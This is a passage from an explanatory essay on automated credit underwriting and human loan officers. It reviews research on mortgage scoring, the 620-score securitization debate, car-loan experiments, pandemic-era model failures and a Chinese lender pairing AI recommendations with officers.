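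Later versions of the software also widened access to credit, apparently in part because Freddie Mac accepted more risk. The 1995 version accepted only 45% of these loans, compared with 52% for the underwriters, but the 2000 version accepted 87%. Applied to everyone who sought a loan through the system in 2002, the 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of applicants from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version 83%. Gates and colleagues attribute the rise to better prediction, but the delinquency rate among accepted loans in the sample also rose, from 0.21 of the average under the 1995 version to about 0.70 under the 2000 version. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* describes Freddie Mac altering Loan Prospector to approve thousands of borderline borrowers to meet its affordable housing goals, which changes the recommendation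 without making the score more accurate.

### Did the software discriminate less?

Underwriters can treat applicants differently because of their race when they meet them in person or are free to override a score. In 1999 Deposit Guaranty Bank settled a discrimination case with the Department of Justice. A lawyer for the American Bankers Association, quoted in the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), blamed loan officers' freedom to ignore the score, not the scoring model.

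*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) compared traditional lenders with "FinTech" lenders, which take applications online and assess them by algorithm. It estimated that discrimination led to the rejection of 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applications between 2009 and 2015. According to NBER's summary, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often, while the algorithmic lenders showed no difference.

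In their working paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues reported that algorithmic lenders discriminated less on price. In the published version (2022), they found that black and Latino borrowers paid more than equally risky white borrowers, at a cost of over $450 million a year. The gap was about as large at FinTech lenders as elsewhere on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitized, and FinTech lenders had a smaller gap only on some government-insured loans. A lender whose algorithm takes no account of race can still charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

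*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential application data that include the software's recommendations. Differences in recorded risk explained all but one to two percentage points of the racial gap in refusals, and the remainder was at least partly due to risk factors missing from the data. The race-blind software also approved minority applicants less often, because they tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home. Automation therefore probably removed some unequal treatment by staff, but there may have been less of it than the 2019 figures suggest, and the larger gap in credit records remained.

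### The jump at 620

During the boom, more and more lenders sold loans to investment banks instead of to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The growth was fastest in subprime lending, which served borrowers with weak credit at higher interest rates. It grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005, and the share that lenders securitized rose from under 30% to over 80% by 2006. Nobody guaranteed these securities, and investors judged them by the hard information that came with each loan, above all the borrower's credit score.

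*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) examines whether selling loans to investors made lenders less careful. It argues that investors and rating agencies had turned Freddie Mac's warning about credit scores below 620 into a rule of thumb, so a lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 620 rather than 619. A lender that expects to keep a loan has good reason to make the effort to find out whether the borrower's job is safe, but one that expects to sell it will get the same price whatever it learns.

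The data covered more than a million subprime loans from 2001 to 2006. Among "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income, about twice as many securitized loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below. Interest rates and down payments were nearly the same on both sides. Yet the borrowers with slightly better scores defaulted more often, by about half to one percentage point, compared with an average default rate of around 5%.

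Two other comparisons support their explanation. Georgia and New Jersey briefly enforced strict laws against predatory lending, which made rating agencies reluctant to rate pools containing loans from those states. While the laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 nearly vanished, and loans just above that score no longer defaulted more than loans just below it. Both patterns returned once the states relaxed the laws. The second comparison involves loans with full proof of income and assets. The number of these loans jumped at 600, but defaults did not, because lenders already had so much hard information on file that they had less to gain from looking further.

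Bubb and Kaufman accept that lenders checked borrowers scoring below 620 more carefully, but they think lenders did so because Freddie Mac had told them to and the software sent more of those borrowers to an underwriter. The extra checks would produce the same jump in defaults even if every lender kept every loan. Suppose a manual check costs $1,000 and catches half of future defaulters, and each default costs $50,000. The check pays for itself only if the borrower's risk of default is above 4%. Borrowers with a 3.9% risk are approved unchecked, and 3.9% of them default. Borrowers with a 4.1% risk are checked, and about 2.1% of those who pass default. The borrowers with better scores then default almost twice as often, even though the lender has acted sensibly.

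Bubb and Kaufman tested their explanation with data that included loans the lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. The jumps also continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for these securities had shut down. The Georgia and New Jersey laws restricted risky lending directly, so they could have reduced defaults even if lenders could still sell loans just as easily.

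Keys and his co-authors replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, and that the 620 rule operated only in the private one. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data on both prime and subprime loans, including loans that banks had kept, and again found that securitization weakened screening of low-documentation subprime borrowers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since buyers in both had owned at least 18% of the loans in their main sample at different times. Bubb and Kaufman's objection seems strong enough that the jump at 620 can't by itself prove that selling loans made lenders careless.

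Both sides agree, however, that lenders looked more closely at applicants scoring just below 620, and that this kept out some bad risks. This is surprising evidence in favour of human underwriters, who did poorly in Freddie Mac's test. The two findings are compatible if underwriters are bad at weighing the facts in a standard file but can be useful when they gather information the file doesn't contain.

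### Why the models missed the defaults

Rating agencies estimated losses with statistical models fitted to earlier loans. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that those models depended on the work of loan officers, which no one had recorded.

In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants have the same credit score and down payment, and 20 of them would default. In 1998 the lender expects to keep its loans, so a loan officer calls employers, questions a suspicious appraisal and turns away 15 of the 20. The lender makes 85 loans and 5 go bad, a default rate of about 6%. A model built only on hard information about these loans, such as the score and down payment, therefore predicts that 6% of borrowers with this score will default. By 2005 the lender sells nearly all its loans, and investors pay the same price for every loan with this score, so the officer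 stops calling employers. The lender makes all 100 loans and 20 go bad. The model still predicts 6%, and it is wrong because the lender's screening changed, not because the applicants or the meaning of their scores did.

This is another effect of selective labels. The model was trained on people who had passed both the score and the officer's review, so its estimate of how well the score predicted repayment included the effect of the officer's screening. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that a pattern in past data may no longer hold when people's incentives change.

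The data on subprime loans fit the argument. In 1997, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained only about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans, which suggests that lenders were also pricing something else. By 2006, they explained almost half. Rajan and his co-authors fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and in most years for those without proof of income. These were the people a loan officer would have learned most about by making enquiries. A model fitted to early low-documentation loans was about right on average for similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off.

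This evidence is indirect, because there are no records of the phone calls that loan officers stopped making. More borrowers with hidden problems may also have applied in the later years. But the pattern of errors is what one would expect if lenders had stopped collecting soft information.

### Changing the facts to fit the score

The hard information discussed so far was true but incomplete, but a loan officer can also make it false. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans (not mortgages) at a large European bank between 2008 and 2010. The bank's system refused everyone who scored below the cut-off. Officers couldn't override it, but they could change the applicant's details and ask for a new score. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what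 terms, but not on defaults.

One system recorded every attempt, though officers generally didn't know this. On 4 May 2009 an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. It just missed the cut-off. The officer raised the stated income to €1,950 and cut the stated debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then raised the debts to €19,000, and it failed again. After changing them back to €10,000, the officer made the loan.

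Officers could have had honest reasons for some corrections, so the researchers checked which applications had repeated attempts and how those loans performed. Repeated attempts were most common for applications that had narrowly missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened its cut-off in January 2009, the extra attempts shifted to the new threshold. Loans that had needed more attempts defaulted more often, especially if the officer had made the changes within minutes. The later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that the practice was widespread and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

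The bank had removed its officers' discretion over the decision but not over the inputs. Mortgage software had the same weakness. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) warned that the software's recommendations were worthless if an underwriter ignored warning signs or entered false data, and that mortgage fraud was rising.

Officers whose pay depends on volume also lend badly when they use their own judgment, so scoring didn't create the problem of bad incentives, though it doesn't cure it. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) reports an experiment in which a lender switched officers from fixed salaries to pay by volume. The officers made 31% more small-business loans, and the default rate rose by 28%.

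### How much of the crisis scoring explains

Falling house prices probably account for more of the defaults than any change in screening. While prices were rising, a borrower in trouble could often sell the house or refinance. Once prices fell, the same borrower might owe more than the house was worth. Rajan and his co-authors tried to separate the two causes by updating their model each year, then adding the later change in each state's house prices, which no forecaster could have known. For loans made in 2006, the model underestimated the default rate by 15.1 percentage points without the later price changes and by 6.1 points with them.

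So falling prices explain about nine of the fifteen points. Lost soft information explains at most the other six, since fraud and other changes in lending also contributed to them. But the models were already failing on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising, so falling prices can't be the whole explanation.

The jump in defaults at 620 grew as the crisis approached. Keys and colleagues put it at 2.3 percentage points for low-documentation loans made in 2005 and 4.4 points for those made in 2006, well above their estimate for the whole period. These figures only compare borrowers just above and below 620, so they would not reflect carelessness that affected both groups. Securitization alone is not a sufficient explanation. Bubb and Kaufman point out that lenders had securitized about 65% of new mortgages by value in 1993 and 68% in 2006. The large change was in subprime lending,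 where the buyers of the loans offered no guarantee and many borrowers had given no proof of income.

The underwriting software also played a smaller part in the worst loans than one might expect. In December 2006, Credit Slips noted that lenders typically still underwrote the riskier grades of subprime loan by hand. Some subprime lenders used Loan Prospector or similar programs, and some private loan buyers required it. But scoring probably did more damage when loans were resold, because it let investors buy loans from lenders they didn't know, made to borrowers nobody had questioned closely. The same scores would have done much less harm without rising house prices and loan buyers who paid for volume.

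### Who answered for the loans

When a loan failed, the lender could say that the score had met the buyer's standard, and Freddie Mac could say that the lender had made the decision. Freddie Mac's director of corporate relations told the San Francisco Fed in 2003 that Loan Prospector "does not deny a mortgage application". The rating agencies relied on lenders' data, and investors relied on the agencies. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, but investors had already bought securities based on the old estimates.

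Contracts did assign some of the responsibility. Lenders gave warranties about the loans they sold, and often had to take back a loan that defaulted within the first three months. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also sue, or stop doing business with, a lender that broke their underwriting rules. These terms worked best against false statements, such as an invented income, and very early defaults. A loan officer who reported the score correctly but never asked whether the borrower's employer was about to close had probably not violated them, even if asking would have stopped the loan.

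Bank regulators did not fill this gap. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, advised examiners in its guide that they needed no more information about a scoring system if the lender relied on a generic score. Bhide (2017) contrasts this advice with the guide's warnings that lenders' own models might include facts correlated with race or sex. A bank that looked for information beyond the bureau score could therefore expect more questions than one that relied on the score alone.

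Many lenders' mistakes put them out of business, but independent mortgage companies had little capital of their own to lose. The federal government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 and supported them with public money. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required firms that securitize mortgages, or the lenders that make them, to keep 5% of the risk, with some exceptions. The rule rests on the belief that lenders had stopped screening borrowers because they could sell the loans. Keys and Bubb, with their respective co-authors, still disagree about whether this happened.

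## Car loans: human and machine underwriters compared

Car lenders make many small loans, and most defaults happen within two or three years. At least one large lender also randomly assigned each application to a person or a program. This makes car loans the best place to compare human and automated underwriting directly.

### One lender before and after scoring

*The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studied a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or bad credit records. According to an earlier draft, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009), the average applicant had a household income of about $28,000, and almost a third of applicants had no bank account. The company charged close to 30% interest, and more than 60% of its loans defaulted.

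Until June 2001, dealership staff asked applicants about their income, family and debts, wrote down little of it, and picked a suitable car for them. Every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then began buying credit bureau records and scoring applicants. It raised the minimum down payment to up to $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and let the least risky borrow more for newer cars.

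| | Riskiest applicants, 2000 | Riskiest, 2001–02 | Safest applicants, 2000 | Safest, 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who bought a car | 24% | 12% | 57% | 57% |
| Average price | $7,851 | $8,504 | $8,703 | $9,828 |
| Default rate | 70% | 62% | 62% | 59% |
| Profit per sale | $1,331 | $2,536 | $2,267 | $3,325 |

Profit rose by more than $1,000 a sale in both groups, but for different reasons. Among the riskiest applicants, the higher down payment halved the number of buyers. In earlier work at the same lender, the economists had found that each extra $100 of down payment deterred two or three applicants in a hundred, and that people who could barely raise the minimum were especially likely to default. The company could therefore keep out many bad risks without formally refusing them. Profit per sale in this group almost doubled, but because sales halved, profit per applicant hardly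 changed.

The safest applicants bought as often as before and defaulted only slightly less, but they bought more expensive cars. The average price rose by $1,125, while the cars cost the company only $431 more. At such high interest rates, a larger loan to someone who repays it is very profitable. Part of the gain therefore came from selling these customers more expensive cars at a higher markup.

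A before-and-after comparison can include the effects of changes other than scoring. The economy weakened in 2001, but that should have made the later loans worse, and adjusting for local unemployment and house prices increased the estimated gain per sale. A bigger limitation is that the dealership staff had never had credit bureau records, so the study measures the combined effect of new information, a score and new lending rules. It doesn't show whether the formula would have made better decisions than a salesman with the same information.

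### Good and bad dealerships

Before scoring, the most profitable third of dealerships earned about $1,000 more per sale than the least profitable third, although their applicants looked similar on paper. Most of the difference came from defaults. Among medium-risk buyers, 63% defaulted at the more profitable dealerships and 73% at the less profitable ones.

One explanation is that some managers were better at telling who would repay. If so, a score should help the weaker managers most and narrow the gap. The published article, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that profits became more alike and suggests that scoring may have replaced local information of uneven quality. In Meehl's book, the equation's forecast likewise helped mainly the weaker student counsellors.

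The 2009 draft reached the opposite conclusion. In the raw figures the worse dealerships gained more, but some of them had probably had an unlucky year in 2000 and would have recovered anyway. After adjusting for buyers and local conditions, Einav and colleagues found no link between a dealership's earlier profits and its gain from scoring. At the time, they thought dealerships differed mainly in how well they collected debts, a skill that a score does not replace. The changed conclusion suggests that the narrowing depends on how it is measured, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in profits.

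### A randomized experiment

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) has a much better comparison. It studies a lender that bought subprime car loans from more than 4,000 American dealers. A dealer sent each customer's application to several lenders, and each lender decided whether to bid for the loan and at what interest rate. The dealer then chose the bid that was most profitable for the dealership among those the customer would accept.

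From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application, with equal chances, to one of its underwriters or to a program. Dealers and borrowers didn't know about the experiment. Jansen and colleagues report that it covered about 2 million applications, which led to some 140,000 loans.

The program was a fairly simple regression equation that estimated the risk of default from facts about the borrower, the car and the loan. The underwriters used the lender's guidelines to place each borrower in a risk tier, and every borrower in a tier got the same rate. Sometimes a dealer told them something about the customer that was not in the application.

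The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 23.5% of the underwriters' loans defaulted, and the program's default rate was 1.6 points lower. The program also charged about 0.44 points more interest. Many loans were still running when the data ended in 2019, so the researchers had to estimate how those would turn out. Among roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the program's lead in profit was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

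Random assignment removes much of the selective labels problem that weakened Freddie Mac's test, because the underwriters and the program chose from the same pool of applicants and ended up with about the same number of loans. The lender could therefore compare how the two sets of loans performed. But Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, points out that without data on the refused applicants, outsiders can't check that random assignment produced two similar groups.

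According to the published abstract, human underwriters and the program performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The online appendix divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio, and gives the program's lead in profit, in percentage points, for each combination.

| | Lowest third of credit scores | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heaviest debts** | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
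| **Moderate debts** | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| **Lightest debts** | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The program did better than the underwriters in every cell, so "similar" overstates how well the underwriters did. Its lead at this lender was largest with the riskiest borrowers, the difficult cases that supporters of automation wanted underwriters to concentrate on.

### What the underwriters were paid for

The underwriters may have judged risk badly, or they may have been good at a different task, winning loans. According to Indarte, they earned about $41 for each contract the lender won, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. The payment per contract gave them a reason to bid low.

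One of the lender's rules illustrates this. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Suppose a high-risk borrower wants $17,600 for a car worth $14,000, a ratio of 125.7%. The bid will probably lose at the higher rate. If the borrower adds $100 to the down payment, the ratio falls to 125% and the underwriter can offer the ordinary rate. This makes the underwriter much more likely to earn $41, though it hardly changes the loan's risk.

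The share of loans made by human underwriters jumped just below a loan-to-value ratio of 125%. Their borrowers there had lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies than the program's borrowers. The program's lead in profit was 7.5 points just below 125%, compared with 2.3 points at nearby ratios, and its advantage in three-year defaults was 8 points larger than at those ratios. The underwriters do not seem to have falsified anything, unlike the loan officers at the European bank who rewrote applicants' incomes. Jansen and colleagues found no significant sign that underwriters had overstated car values to get below 125%.

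Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because the program also did better on loans far from the line. Jansen and his co-authors think the underwriters also struggled to weigh many facts at once, since their results fell off most on loans whose outcome was hard to predict. Indarte is not sure that this is a separate cause. Underwriters may find complicated loans easier to manipulate for their own gain, and she suggests testing whether they beat the program at maximizing their own pay. The experiment shows that this lender gained by replacing these underwriters under this pay scheme, but not how well they would have chosen on a fixed salary.

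There is also evidence in favor of discretion. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin studied another indirect lender, where head office set a price list and local sales staff could depart from it. They estimate that the staff's adjustments raised profits by about 11%. But setting a price is a different skill from predicting default. It depends partly on how much the customer wants the car, which sales staff can often see.

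### When the pandemic came

The experiment's data ended in July 2019, eight months before the pandemic closed much of the American economy. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, asks how automated underwriting did after that. Lenders that sell securities backed by car loans must report every loan to the Securities and Exchange Commission, including whether a person or a program approved it. Khoei used 4.5 million loans for new cars made between 2018 and 2022. Programs approved 84% of them, but the share varied widely by lender. Ford Credit automated almost all of its approvals, while staff approved more than half of the loans at Nissan Finance and all of them at Fifth Third Bank.

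Khoei compared about 180,000 loans to borrowers whose credit scores were within 20 points of a threshold where the chance of automated approval jumped. At Nissan, that chance rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. A borrower with 719 is much like one with 721, but is more likely to get a human underwriter. At Volkswagen, the chance rose by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 at 700. Comparing all automated loans with all manual ones would be unfair to the underwriters, because programs approve the easy applications and leave the doubtful ones to people.

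The method then divides the change in the default rate by the change in the share of automated loans. Suppose crossing a threshold raises the automated share by 8 percentage points and the default rate by 0.4 points. If nothing else changes at the threshold, all the extra defaults must come from those 8 loans in every hundred, so automation has raised their default risk by 5 points (0.4 divided by 0.08).

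Before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference between automated and manual loans. Afterwards, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to manual ones, by 9.1 points within two years and 14.3 points within three. A second comparison, between lenders that automated everything and lenders that used both methods, covers borrowers with all kinds of credit scores. First-year defaults at the fully automated lenders rose by 1.2 points relative to the others. The rise was concentrated among borrowers with below-average credit scores, low incomes, or large loans relative to the value of the car. Khoei concludes that programs fitted to past data failed when past patterns no longer held, as the mortgage models had before 2008.

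The conclusion is plausible, but the estimates are weaker than they look. Only 1.4% of the loans near the thresholds defaulted within two years, so an effect of 9.1 points is very large. Default rates near the thresholds also fell during the pandemic, when the government was sending people money and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of borrowers just below the thresholds and 1.8% of those just above defaulted within two years. The average for later loans was well under 1%.

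A general fall in defaults could produce a result like Khoei's by itself. Suppose defaults dropped by three quarters on both sides of the threshold, to about 0.6% and 0.45%. The gap would shrink from 0.7 points to less than 0.2, because the same proportional drop takes more points off a higher default rate. Borrowers above the threshold, who more often had automated loans, would lose about half a point of their advantage. In the later period, crossing a threshold raised the automated share by about 5.6 points, and half a point divided by 0.056 is about 9 points. That is very close to Khoei's estimate, although in this example neither people nor programs became better or worse at choosing borrowers. Khoei adjusts for credit scores, but the adjustment assumes that their relationship to default stayed the same throughout.

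The comparison between lenders does allow that relationship to change, but it has a milder version of the same weakness. The lenders that used both methods started with a much higher first-year default rate than the fully automated lenders (2.5%, against 0.4%), so they had more room to improve.

Two studies that Khoei cites make her explanation more believable. In a Chinese study by Bao and Huang (2021), late payments rose sharply on loans from online lenders but not on bank loans. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) found that American online lenders to small businesses cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 because they could no longer rely on their models.

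### Do the two studies disagree?

Khoei's finding of no difference in normal times is compatible with the experiment. Her borrowers near the thresholds had an average credit score of 722 and paid about 3% interest, while the experiment's borrowers paid about 19%. The program's lead in the experiment was generally smaller with safer borrowers. Khoei's pre-pandemic estimate for three-year defaults was also too imprecise to detect a gap as small as the experiment's 1.6 points, since its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

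The two studies found opposite results for the riskiest borrowers. In the experiment, the program had its largest advantage over underwriters with these borrowers, while in the pandemic automated lenders seem to have done worst with them. Both results could be correct. Poor borrowers with large debts differ a lot in how likely they are to repay, so in ordinary years a formula based on thousands of similar cases is most useful for them. They are also the first to lose their jobs in a crisis, when an underwriter who has heard that the local hotels are closing has information that the formula lacks. But the lenders and their customers also differed, and the underwriters' pay probably did too. Only an experiment that ran through a recession could separate these causes.

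### Too few underwriters

Khoei has no record of what the underwriters were thinking, so she infers it from the terms of the loans. Near the thresholds, manual loans became smaller than automated ones, both in dollars and relative to the value of the car. Khoei says underwriters also shortened their loans, but that difference was not statistically significant. She suggests that underwriters expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic had hit, and distrusted credit scores that had risen for temporary reasons. For example, a waitress's score might have risen from 690 to 725 because her card company had let her skip payments and she had used a government cheque to pay down her balance. A program with a threshold at 720 would then classify her as a better risk, while an underwriter who saw "restaurant" on her application might offer her a smaller loan.

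Lenders couldn't refit their models straight away, because they first had to see how loans made in the new conditions turned out. Khoei says major changes also needed approval from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but she cites no rule. She finds that the gap narrowed within three years and attributes this to updated models, though the end of government support may also have contributed. But even without a new model, a lender can become more careful by raising its cut-off score.

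The other remedy was to send more applications to people, but fully automated lenders had no underwriters to send them to. Khoei reports that lenders with both methods did this, but the automated share fell by only 2.6 points. (In her regression table, the fall appears to be among the fully automated lenders instead, so even this small shift is uncertain.) Existing underwriters were already busy. New ones needed a long time to develop judgment, and even experienced recruits had to learn the lender's policies and get to know its dealers. Car lenders had been short of underwriters before the pandemic, which made hiring harder. Mortgage lenders also had trouble finding enough loan officers, according to research by Fuster and colleagues (2021) that Khoei cites.

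After the pandemic began, interest rates at fully automated lenders rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to lenders that used both methods. The increase was about one point larger for people with below-average credit scores than for everyone else. Khoei thinks the lenders knew their programs had become less reliable and charged more to cover the losses. Borrowers who repaid in full were charged the higher rates too, and going from 4% to 5% on a $30,000 loan over 69 months adds about $950 in interest.

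## A small-business lender that removed its loan officers and then hired new ones

When the pandemic made their models less reliable, fully automated car lenders had no underwriters to turn to. A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, had also stopped using human judgment, but later hired new loan officers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the loans it made after hiring them.

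### From loan officers to AI and back

From 2016 to 2020 the company's loan officers decided every application, using financial records and what they could learn about the owner's reputation. In 2021 the company gave all decisions to an AI system. In mid-2023 it hired new loan officers, and since then the AI has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the final decision.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, and an automated lender deals with risky applicants largely by charging them more. If one in five borrowers of a given type repaid nothing, the lender would have to charge the other four 25% just to get its money back. Under the cap, it would have to refuse all five unless someone could tell which one would default. Second, competition had increased, and the company wanted a wider range of customers,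 for whom soft information probably mattered more.

The company did not bring back its former officers. It hired experienced ones from other financial institutions.

### How the company decides a loan now

A business owner applies through an app, a website or a branch. A "customer officer" helps with the form and collects financial statements. The AI combines these with more than 20,000 variables from the national credit registry, data vendors and records of personal spending. It recommends approval or refusal, and either way it proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term.

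The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer can change any of the terms or override a refusal, and must write down the reasons and anything new that came up. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished.

The officers used this freedom heavily. In the 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, they lent more than the AI proposed (about 162,000 yuan on average, against 127,000), at lower rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17). The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. This share covers only approved loans, so it doesn't measure how often officers overruled the AI across all applications.

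### Calculating what an officer adds

The researchers know what each loan earned on the officer's terms, but they have to estimate what it would have earned on the AI's. They assume that a borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much and repaid in the same pattern. For loans the AI would have refused, they assume the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

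| | AI's terms | Officer's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 100,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| Interest rate | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| Amount borrowed | 50,000 (assumed) | 100,000 |
| Profit | 3,491 (calculated) | 5,933 |

The officer's decision earned 2,442 yuan more than the AI's, or 2.44% of the amount lent, but the officer lent twice as much. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar customer on the AI's terms, it would have earned 6,982 yuan in total, and the officer's decision would count as a loss compared with the AI's. The method therefore suits a lender that is short of good customers better than one that is short of funds. This limitation matters because differences in loan size account for most of the measured differences in profit.

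By this method, officers added an average of 0.21% of the amount lent, and the median was almost the same. They raised profit on 57% of loans and lowered it on 43%. After the researchers trimmed the extremes, the effects ranged from about −24% to +11%, so the officers' worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained.

The officers' average lead over the AI in profit is too small, and depends too much on the assumptions, to settle whether the officers were worth having. The AI proposed an average interest rate of 18.2%, but the researchers replaced its rate on every loan it would have refused, which lowered the average used to calculate its profit to 16.4%. With the AI's own rates, its calculated profit would be higher and the officers' lead could disappear.

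### When officers helped and when they did harm

The results on differences between loans are more useful. To find out what officers had learned in the interviews, research assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, and the researchers used those to train a language model to sort the rest.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution (percentage points) |
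|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Comment is unusually long | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
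| Customer officer works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approval close to a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 |

Soft information was associated with better decisions, but its benefits were smaller than most of the harms. Loans did worse when the officer came from the borrower's home province, probably because officers were lenient, even though these officers might be expected to know more about the borrower. In a separate study, *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that loan officers treated local and non-local borrowers more equally when they started from an algorithm's decision, which they adjusted only modestly. Giving officers just a credit score had no such effect.

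The company pressured loan officers to approve loans. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time, and officers who had fallen behind made worse decisions. Remote areas were also a problem. Loan officers are supposed to check in person that customer officers aren't misrepresenting applicants, but they probably make fewer of these visits when the journey is long.

The largest loss came with borrowers who also owed money elsewhere. Their cases are complicated, and the AI has more of the relevant data. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) had already found that a machine learning model was substantially better than small-business loan officers at processing hard information. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better. One officer told them that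 after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". But the data don't show whether an officer distrusts the AI or finds the case difficult. Asking for a bank statement is also weak evidence of distrust, since a careful officer might want to check something the applicant said.

None of these circumstances explains much of the variation in what officers added. Even a model that includes the strongest one, loans elsewhere, explains only about 2% of it. So the company still can't predict very well which interventions will be worthwhile.

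### A change in pay

At first the company paid officers a salary and a bonus without explicitly considering how their loans performed. In July 2024 it began to give equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous twelve months.

The loss on loans to borrowers from an officer's home province then shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 points, and the gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79. Officers seem to have become less lenient towards people they felt connected to and to have used soft information better. In the randomized experiment in car lending, pay also appeared to be one reason human underwriters did worse than a program.

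Other problems got worse. The loss on borrowers with loans elsewhere rose from 1.32 to 1.72 points, and peak hours, which had made no difference before July, now brought a loss of 0.60. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers trusted the AI less and tired more easily once they had more at stake. But at about the same time, the company also separated loan approval from the department that recruits borrowers, and the officers had six more months of practice. Comparing two halves of a year can't distinguish these effects from that of the change in pay.

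### Defaults the calculation can't see

Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower would have defaulted on the same share of the loan whether the AI or the officer had set the terms. Suppose the AI would have lent a bakery 50,000 yuan, which it could have repaid. The officer lends 150,000, and the bakery fails to repay 60,000, or 40%. Applying the same rate to the smaller loan attributes to the AI a loss of 20,000 yuan that would never have happened. This understates the damage from officers' generosity in the cases where it did the most harm.

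Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the loans that didn't default, and most of the results held. That doesn't answer the objection, because it leaves out the bakery. Liu proposes estimating how the chance of late payment changes with a loan's size, rate and length, and using the estimates to predict what would have happened on the AI's terms.

The data also include only loans that officers approved. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely refuse someone the AI would accept, so the missing applications are mostly ones the AI would refuse too. Liu accepts that leaving them out would not affect the average, but is less sure about the results for soft information. If officers approve doubtful applicants only when they hear something encouraging, the comments in the data may partly reflect which applicants were approved.

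Very few borrowers in the sample ultimately failed to repay their principal. This may reflect the company's persistence in collecting debts as well as the judgment of the officers, who had approved many people against the AI's advice. Staff call and visit borrowers who fall behind, and may contact their relatives and business partners to shame them into paying. If that fails, the company sues, and China has no personal bankruptcy. Collectors also helped American lenders keep their losses low in the 1930s. An officer's note that a borrower's son will help to repay may prove right because it gives the collectors someone else to ask.

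### Two experiments with overrides

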